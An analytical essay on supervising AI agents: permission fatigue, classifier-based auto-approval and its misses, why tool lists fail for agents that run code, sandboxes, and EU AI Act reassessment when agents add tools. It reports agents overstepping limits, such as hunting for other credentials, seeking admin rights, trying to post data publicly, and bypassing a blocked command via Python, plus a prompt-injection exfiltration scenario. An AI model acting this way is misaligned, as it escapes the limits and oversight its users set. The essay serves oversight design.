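For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read an agent's permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve them by default. People tend to overstate their own diligence, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower. About three quarters said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, where care matters most.

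Reading an approval request doesn't help if the request leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those cases, users had switched on automatic approval. The paper attributes 31 of the 105 to uninformative requests. For example, a user who approves the command `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code that file contains without seeing it in the request.

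### What changes with experience

In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, about a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeats the purpose of a fast assistant.

Users can approve more actions automatically and still supervise an agent closely. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that experienced users of Claude Code let more actions through automatically but also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have moved from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in. Some of the rise in automatic approval may also have come from users taking time to adjust Claude Code's settings, since it asked about every action by default.

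A user can step in when an agent is gradually rewriting a document in the wrong style, but this works badly when the agent deletes a database or sends a payment, because the damage is done before the user can react. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions may therefore mean that there was less to correct.

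### Letting a model approve instead

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission requests with an automatic check. Since August 2026 it has been the default on several of the company's plans, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), newer versions of the program start in it on every plan. An action goes through up to three stages:

1. Tools that only read or search run at once, and so do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
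2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, since the user can review and reverse them later.
3. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and outside tools, goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

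Anthropic found that auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in a test. The testers refused only six of the 116 it missed, so a tired person would have added little as a second check.

Those commands were clearly dangerous, but real cases are harder to judge. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a program), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the change's history. The classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

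Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have done different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

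A company can also combine the two, with software that refers only the riskiest actions to a person. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking a reviewer about every action can be less safe than asking less often, based on a model of a reviewer who tires rather than on human participants. Anthropic's figures make this plausible. Suppose a filter refers 90% of dangerous actions to a reviewer and hardly any harmless ones. If the reviewer stays as alert as the testers were early on, she refuses 17% of the dangerous actions she sees, or about 15% of all of them. If she has to answer every request, she may refuse only 5%. Fifteen percent is better but still poor, so the content and clarity of the requests matter as well as their frequency.

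### Whether a new tool is harder to judge than an action

When an agent asks to take one action, the request covers a single use of a tool with particular inputs, but a request to add a tool covers every use that the permissions allow, including uses nobody has thought of. For example, a manager can read an email to a supplier about invoice 417 before approving it, but when she approves an email tool, she can't yet read the messages the agent will write next month.

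None of these studies measured how well people judge requests for new tools, but Yan tested something similar. A language model read the names, descriptions and input formats of 120 tools and decided what each could do, such as spend money or delete things. Three people had already labelled the tools from the same information. Yan then simulated rules that each banned one type of action. The model let through 14% of the tools that a rule should have stopped and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. When it classified ten difficult tools repeatedly, its action labels for five of them changed between runs.

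The problem is probably worse than the experiment suggests. Neither the model nor the people ran the tools, so if a tool's description left out something harmful, the experiment didn't count that as a mistake. However, the sample deliberately included many ambiguous tools, which makes the problem look worse than it is.

People also seem reluctant to settle permissions in advance. One group of Yan's participants set a standing rule for each of four types of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the actions that went beyond the task, and their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people without rules. Yan added some participants to this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The few "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered.

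Requests for tools do have one advantage: they come up less often than requests for single actions. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Users may have rejected many plans out of taste rather than caution, but they had at least read them. Approving a new tool, like approving a plan, is a larger decision, so users might give it similar attention.

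Reviewing a tool request more carefully won't reveal how the agent will use the tool later. The request should therefore state what the tool can reach and change, and approving the tool shouldn't count as approving everything it can do. For example, the manager could approve an email tool and still have to confirm any message to a new address.

OpenClaw's perfect score against 40 lasting attacks depended entirely on the user's approval. If real users refused the changes these attacks attempted only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, about 35 of the 40 would succeed.

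### Why a list of tools doesn't limit an agent that can run code

A list of permitted tools works well when the tools are narrow, because the surrounding software blocks anything that isn't on the list. A weather tool, for example, can only look up the weather, whatever input the model sends. An auditor can therefore work out what the agent can do from what each tool does, which inputs it accepts, and how the tools work in combination.

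A command line is also a single entry on the list, but it can run any program the agent writes. The result depends on which files the program can open, which passwords it can use and which computers it can contact, and none of these appears on the list.

A list of forbidden commands has the same weakness. If a company blocks `rm`, the agent can delete the same files with one line of Python. A model that gets an error message often tries another method, so this can happen even when the agent isn't trying to evade the rule.

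Many users have given their agents this freedom, perhaps without realising it. Anthropic reports that 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed nearly as much, such as one that allows any command beginning with `python`. Auto mode ignores these broad rules because the classifier would otherwise never receive the most dangerous commands.

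An agent that operates a computer through the screen has similar freedom without writing code. It could install any program or sign up for any online service that an employee could on that computer, unless a limit outside the agent prevented it.

### CUAWright

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Lu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CUAWright*, who built an agent that acts only through a command line. The list of things the model can call has one entry and never changes. The programs available to the agent at step *t* are a different matter:

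𝒫ₜ = 𝒫ₑₙᵥ ∪ 𝒫ₐ₉ₑₙₜ(*w*ₜ)

Here 𝒫ₑₙᵥ is the set of programs that came with the computer, *w*ₜ is the agent's folder, and 𝒫ₐ₉ₑₙₜ(*w*ₜ) is the set of programs the agent has saved there. This last set can grow with every command.

The agent's toolset grew quickly in practice. Lu and colleagues ran the agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on 105 tasks from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs. The agent saved at least one file of executable code in 89 of the tasks (84.8%). It saved 776 files in all, nearly nine for each of those tasks. Of these, 192 (24.7%) counted as reused because they appeared in at least two separate commands. In one task, the agent had to find medical records among a user's files, so it wrote a program that combined all the images into one picture to check them together.

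These results show that an agent whose tool list has one fixed entry can still write hundreds of new programs. This broke no rule, because the system was designed to let the agent write its own tools. Of the five arrangements, this is formally (a), where people choose every tool, but the agent was also writing tools unprompted, which is half of (e). The numbers don't show that the agent built up a lasting toolset, because Lu and colleagues counted reuse only within a task, and three quarters of the files didn't meet even that standard.

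A command line also gives an agent access to ready-made tools that aren't on its list. In a test on computer-aided design, Lu and colleagues compared CUAWright with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Codex had the design software's functions registered as MCP tools, while CUAWright had none registered and ran the same software by typing commands. CUAWright scored 2.5 to 3.7 points higher. Removing the design tools from the list would have stopped Codex from calling them through it, but CUAWright could still have run the software.

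Removing the command line would make the agent less useful. On the OSWorld tasks, CUAWright earned 67.9% of the available credit at about $4 per task, while the same model's official result was 62.7% at about $14. The share of tasks completed in full was almost the same, at 27.6% and 27.3%. When Lu and colleagues told the agent not to change files through commands, it completed only 15.5% in full. That ban also covered ordinary editing, so the drop isn't due only to the loss of new tools.

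The ban was also only an instruction. The agent still had a command line that could write files, so a company couldn't rely on the ban as a limit. Lu and colleagues leave sandboxing and automatic reversal of mistakes to future work.

### The same agent under three sets of limits

Suppose an online shop has an agent that drafts replies to complaints. The agent has three narrow tools. One looks up a single order by its number, one searches the shop's help pages, and one saves a draft for an employee to check and send. The shop's software runs these tools and keeps the passwords they need.

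The shop then considers adding a command line so that the agent can analyse spreadsheets of returned goods. The command line could run on an employee's computer, with her account and an open internet connection, or in a sandbox that has no network connection, holds only the files the shop copies in, and is deleted after each job.

| What the agent can do | Three narrow tools | With a command line on the employee's computer | With a command line in the sandbox |
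|---|---|---|---|
| **Analyse a spreadsheet** | No | Yes | Yes, if the shop copies it in |
| **Write new tools** | No | Yes, and keep them | Yes, until the job ends |
| **Install software from the internet** | No | Yes | No |
| **Read the employee's files and saved passwords** | No | Yes | No |
| **Change the order database** | No | Yes, if a saved password allows it | No |
| **Send customer data out directly** | No | Yes | No |

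A complaint might contain a hidden instruction to collect customers' addresses and send them to a website. With the three narrow tools, the agent can look up orders but can't contact the website. With a command line on the employee's computer, it could write a program that finds a saved database password, copies the customer table and uploads it. In the sandbox, it could write the same program, but the program would find no password and couldn't reach the database or the website.

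The agent has the same list of tools in both versions with a command line, so an auditor who read only the lists could not tell the harmless version from the dangerous one.

The agent could still leak data despite the sandbox, because the shop's software runs the three narrow tools outside it. For example, the agent could write a customer's address into a draft to somebody else. The employee might notice the address before sending the draft. If the shop gave the agent a tool that sends replies without her, the data could leave that way even though the sandbox had no network connection.

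### Where a limit has to sit

For an agent that can run code, the limits that matter are on what its code can reach. An outside system is exposed only if the agent can both contact it and get in:

exposed systems = *N* ∩ *K*

where *N* is the set of systems that the network lets the agent contact and *K* is the set that will accept it, either because they are open to everyone or because it has a valid credential. In the sandbox, *N* is empty, so a stolen password would be useless there.

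**Credentials.** If an agent has a read-only database account, the database refuses any change it attempts, no matter what code the agent has written. The limit fails if the agent can find a password that gives it more access. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent couldn't sign in to a service and searched the computer's settings and files for other keys. In another case, somebody asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent sought a role with full administrative control. Credentials are therefore a reliable limit only if the agent can't get hold of stronger ones or grant itself new ones.

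A network rule limits where data can go by restricting which computers the agent may contact. It can still be too coarse, because one website may host both a company's private code and public pages. When an upload to an internal drive failed, one of Anthropic's agents tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode stopped it. A network rule would have stopped it only by blocking the site, and many programmers need such sites for their work. Anthropic now has the classifier check whether uploaded code is going somewhere public or private, which helps but brings back the risk of a wrong judgement.

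A sandbox keeps the agent's programs away from other files and passwords, so the limits on credentials depend on it. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of practitioners were more willing to grant permissions in an isolated environment. Their trust is justified only if the isolation works, and in tests in 2026, agents reached outside systems without authorisation. Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", since somebody has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

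A list of an agent's tools is still useful when the agent runs in a sandbox, because every tool that runs outside the sandbox is an opening in it. The list needs to include those tools, but not the programs that the agent writes inside the sandbox.

This arrangement also makes better use of human approval. The shop's agent could write as many programs as it liked in its sandbox without approval. A person would decide only on requests for new access, such as a password, a website the agent may contact or a tool that sends messages. Those requests would be few, and each could specify exactly what the agent would be able to reach.

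## When a new tool means the agent must be assessed again

An approval for an agent can cover a list of tools or a rule for changing the list. When it covers a list, people assess the agent with particular tools, versions and permissions, and every addition needs a new decision. Under a rule, the agent may add any tool that passes a set procedure, so people assess that procedure and the limits it enforces. Approving a list suits a fixed toolset, while the middle view requires a rule. Supporters of self-managed toolsets could also accept a rule if it were broad.

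The choice between a list and a rule hardly matters for an agent whose tools change once a year. An agent that adds a tool every week would need 52 decisions a year under a list. If each assessment took three weeks, about three tools would always be waiting, or in use without a valid assessment. Autonomy certificates have the same problem, because a new tool can invalidate them. A rule avoids the queue, but after a year the agent may have 52 tools that no assessor has seen, any of which could be a bad tool that the rule failed to exclude.

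### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act contains a test for when a changed system needs a new assessment. The test matters most for high-risk systems, which include those for certain listed uses, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and those that form part of regulated products, such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, human oversight and accuracy.

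A 2026 amendment postponed these duties by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. In short:

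substantial = not foreseen **and** (compliance affected **or** purpose changed)

Under Article 43(4), a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance, assessed them and recorded them in the technical documentation.

The most detailed analysis of this test is *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by Daniel Schnurr for CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. It lists adding external tools among the changes that may affect compliance. It also cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a company need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Reassessing an agent after one new tool could therefore be much quicker than the first assessment, though somebody still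 has to work out what the tool affects.

Lawyers have little guidance on applying this general test to agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that neither the Act nor the draft technical standards define the term "agent". In June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

### A tool that the agent installed itself

One of CERRE's invented cases is a retailer whose AI system ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, which is a high-risk use. Suppose that this system is an agent, and that it installs a tool that scores video interviews for how well each candidate fits the job. Whether this is a substantial modification depends first on what the provider wrote in the original assessment:

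| How the assessment covered the tool | Substantial modification? | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Foreseen by name** | Almost certainly not | Whether a later version is still the same tool |
| **Foreseen by category** | Probably not, if the provider assessed clear limits for the category | How specific the category has to be |
| **Not foreseen** | Yes, if the tool affects compliance or changes the purpose | How large the effect has to be |

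If the provider tested the video tool with the agent and recorded that the agent might switch it on, the change was foreseen. It doesn't seem to matter that the agent, rather than a person, decided when to switch it on, because the definition doesn't depend on who makes the change. But if the retailer starts using the same tool to pick existing employees for promotion, the purpose has changed, and the provider's assessment doesn't cover that use even though it named the tool.

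The category variant matters most for agents that manage their own tools, but it is also the least certain. In its favour, CERRE notes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment. In another of CERRE's cases, an update to a hospital system that estimates the risks of surgery is probably not substantial if it follows a change plan the provider declared beforehand.

Changes must still stay within the limits of the original risk assessment, and a vague category has no real limits. "Tools that analyse applications" would include a program that reads dates from a CV and one that judges people's faces. A category such as "tools that extract text from documents, give no scores and send nothing outside the company" is much easier to assess, and the video tool would fall outside it. On the most defensible reading, a category counts as foreseen only if the provider could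 test what its riskiest tools would do.

A provider might also rely on the exception in Article 43(4), but the argument for this is weaker. The exception is for systems that continue to learn, for example from feedback. An agent that practises a task and writes a tool from the experience arguably does this, but downloading someone else's program adds a function without any learning. The provider may not need the exception, since a foreseen change already falls outside Article 3(23).

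If nobody foresaw the tool, the need for a new assessment depends on whether the tool affects the agent's compliance or changes its purpose. A program that converts time zones for interview appointments would probably do neither. The video tool probably would affect compliance, because it could make the ranking less accurate for some groups of applicants. CERRE considers a similar change likely to be substantial, but in its example the retailer also adds new company data and begins to evaluate existing staff. CERRE finds the answer less clear if the retailer makes only one of these changes.

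The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, has a similar definition. The Commission's draft guidance on the Act suggests two useful questions: does a software update open new routes of attack, and does it make a known risk more likely or more serious? Even a connector that only reads web pages would open a new route of attack, because it exposes the agent to hidden instructions.

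An agent that installs a tool unprompted has already changed the system by the time anyone asks whether the change was substantial. If it was, the retailer has been ranking applicants with an unassessed system ever since. A high-risk agent therefore needs software that blocks any tool outside the foreseen categories until a person has decided whether adding it would be a substantial change.

### Gradual change and missing baselines

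Fifty-two small additions could transform an agent even if none is substantial alone. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial one, but warns about the burden on companies. It generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rules. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and they would benefit from that reading. The reading is still reasonable, because a provider that fears a new assessment may delay a security fix.

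A company needs a record of small changes to add them up. Bristows' *Spotlight on Agentic AI*, another law firm's analysis, warns that without a replayable history of an agent's tools, memory and permissions, a substantial modification may be "practically unmeasurable". It recommends regular snapshots of all three, monitoring against the assessed baseline, and automatic warnings when the agent's behaviour drifts too far. But if an agent adds a tool on Monday and deletes it on Wednesday, Friday's snapshot won't show it, so the software should also log every installation.

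*AI Agents Under EU Law* goes further and concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It says a provider should begin with an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. Logging new tools would keep part of that inventory current, but it wouldn't reveal when an agent has started to use an old tool in a new way.

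Many agents have no baseline assessment because they are general assistants, not high-risk systems. Under Article 25, a company that builds a CV-ranking product on such an assistant becomes the provider of a high-risk system, because it has changed the assistant's purpose. But if a manager tells a general agent to "deal with the applications" and the agent finds and installs a ranking tool, nobody has decided to build a high-risk system. CERRE considers Article 25 poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the agent's own behaviour.

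The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification narrow the gap a little. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*, they cover agentic systems that coordinate linked actions that serve a high-risk purpose. An agent that ranked applicants with five harmless-looking tools might therefore still count as high-risk. The Commission may still revise the guidelines.

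### Review triggers in Singapore's framework and TrustX

Singapore's governance framework is voluntary, but it covers tool changes more directly. IMDA warns that small modifications can have large effects in a complex system, and tells organisations to define what triggers a review. Its example triggers are technical changes (new models and tool modifications), changes in the business or its surroundings, worse or unusual performance, and new legal requirements.

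IMDA then grades the reviews by risk. Refining a prompt may need only a light review. A new model or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy may need a full one, and a critical change that affects high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment. IMDA treats a tool modification as a trigger for review but doesn't assign it a grade. This is sensible, because a second weather service and a payment connector don't belong in the same grade, but it means each organisation has to grade its own tool changes.

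Letting an agent add tools without asking is itself an autonomy adjustment, so the decision to allow it would be graded as needing a full review, even before the agent had added any tools. CERRE similarly lists changes to human oversight among those that may affect compliance with the EU Act.

The TrustX framework by Liu and colleagues, which also calls for a new assessment when an agent's tooling changes, scores each of its twelve dimensions from 1 to 3. They include how many systems the agent reaches and whether people can undo its actions. The scores and the autonomy level together decide the tier:

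| Risk tier | When it applies | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Every dimension scores 1 | Documentation, audit logs |
| **Medium** | The highest score is 2. L3 or L4 also tips a borderline case from low to medium. | Off-switch, limits on behaviour, closer monitoring |
| **High** | Any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at L5 | Outside validation, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators |

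Adding one tool can move an agent into a higher risk tier. For example, a hypothetical L2 agent might score 1 on everything and work in a single internal system. A tool for a second internal system raises its score for system reach to 2 and makes it medium risk. A connector to an outside company's service raises that score to 3 and makes the agent high risk, even though its average score is only 1.17.

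After that, the tier stops being informative, because the same agent could add a payment tool and stay in the top tier. A company that reviewed its agents only when their tier changed would miss the most dangerous addition, so it should also compare the twelve scores.

The scores also depend on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their rubric gives full authority to execute transactions a 3, but they give their commerce agent, which makes purchases and payments, a 1 for authority to act and rate it medium risk. Under the rubric, it should be high risk. If the rubric's designers can arrive at the wrong tier, a busy product team that has to repeat the assessment every week probably will too.

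### Who answers for a tool the agent chose

Suppose the video tool gives lower scores to applicants with certain accents, and the retailer rejects qualified people as a result. Four parties contributed, and each has a plausible defence:

| Party | What it controlled | Reason to hold it responsible | Its defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer of the agent** | The ability to install tools, and the default limits | It built that ability and knew agents would use it | It never saw the tool or the job applications |
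| **Deployer (the retailer)** | Whether to switch the ability on, and for what work | It chose to use the agent for hiring and profits from it | It can't inspect the model or predict what it will install |
| **User (a recruiter)** | The request, and perhaps an approval | She may have approved the tool or ignored a warning | She asked only for a shortlist |
| **Tool author** | The tool's code and description | The fault is in its program | It may never have meant the tool for hiring |

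Staufer and colleagues found this division of control throughout the agent market at the end of 2025. OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent, and can see how people use it. HubSpot can't anticipate every way its customers will use a Breeze agent, and the customers can't inspect the model. No company in the index had more than limited control over what happens when its agent interacts with outside tools. Staufer and colleagues conclude that no single party is clearly responsible.

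IMDA says that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable. It advises them to settle the rest by contract, with terms covering areas such as security, performance and data protection. This works for a connector that the retailer buys. But when an agent picks up a program from a public registry, the retailer may not know who wrote it, let alone have a contract with them. A vetted catalogue helps here too, because a company can agree terms with suppliers before it lists their tools.

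A deployer can also keep agents from using tools they haven't been tested with. The pharmaceutical company MSD restricts agents that come with outside software to that software's own ecosystem by default. The vendor has tested the agent there, but may not have tested what happens when it acts on other companies' platforms.

Under the EU Act, a third party that makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. When an agent makes the change, it is not obvious from the Act who counts as having made it. The developer seems the better candidate if it shipped the agent with permission to install anything, and the retailer if it removed a limit that the developer had set. CERRE asks for guidance on how to divide responsibility between the two.

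If the retailer does become the provider, the developer must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give targeted access for testing, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The developer is exempt if it expressly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A retailer whose general assistant gradually began ranking applicants could therefore have a provider's duties without any help from the developer.

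These are duties towards regulators. Whether the rejected applicants receive compensation depends on other law, such as the rules on discrimination and product liability. There is a good policy case for making the retailer, as the deployer, answer to the applicants first. They know who it is, it decided to let an agent choose tools for hiring, and it can try to recover its losses from the other parties. The case is weaker if the developer made unprompted installation the default or hid the setting in a menu, because the retailer then never decided to let the agent choose its tools. The recruiter should rarely be held responsible for a tool she didn't know about.

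### Approving a list or approving a rule

The best reason to approve a list of tools, rather than a rule for adding them, is that people know what they are approving. They can test the agent with those tools, including the combinations that worry them, and if one tool causes harm, there is a record of who approved it. Someone who approves a rule consents to tools that may not exist yet and, even with a permission ceiling, can't know what those tools will do together.

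A list also slows an organisation down, which can be an advantage. When GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, introduced coding agents in October 2025, it gave them only to its own employees and allowed no MCP servers. Meanwhile, it tested a procedure for connecting to approved servers from a sandbox. It planned to open this to developers gradually, starting with the design program Figma and adding others according to demand and risk. GovTech had to simplify the procedure because the first version required a complicated set-up on each developer's machine.

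The best reason to approve a rule instead of each new tool is that software can enforce the rule equally strictly on any number of tools, while careful human review gets harder as the number grows. If one agent adds a tool every week, a conscientious person can manage the weekly decision. A company with 100 such agents needs 100 decisions a week, and its reviewers may end up approving tools as carelessly as people approve an agent's commands.

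Assessors can also test an admission rule directly. They could submit 200 tools, 50 of them deliberately harmful or too powerful, and count how many of the 50 are admitted. If three are, the company knows roughly how often its rule admits tools it should reject, and can look for what the three have in common. It should repeat the test with new samples, or it will end up with a rule that stops only the tools used in earlier tests.

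A company can use both kinds of approval for one agent. The retailer might approve a rule for tools that extract text or arrange appointments, and keep a list for anything that scores applicants or contacts them. The EU Act would allow this if a well-defined category counts as foreseen.

Approval of the rule should also expire, perhaps after 20 additions, or sooner if the agent's results on its original tests shift by more than a set margin. The agent that adds a tool every week would then get a full assessment with all its tools in place about every five months, instead of 52 partial ones a year.
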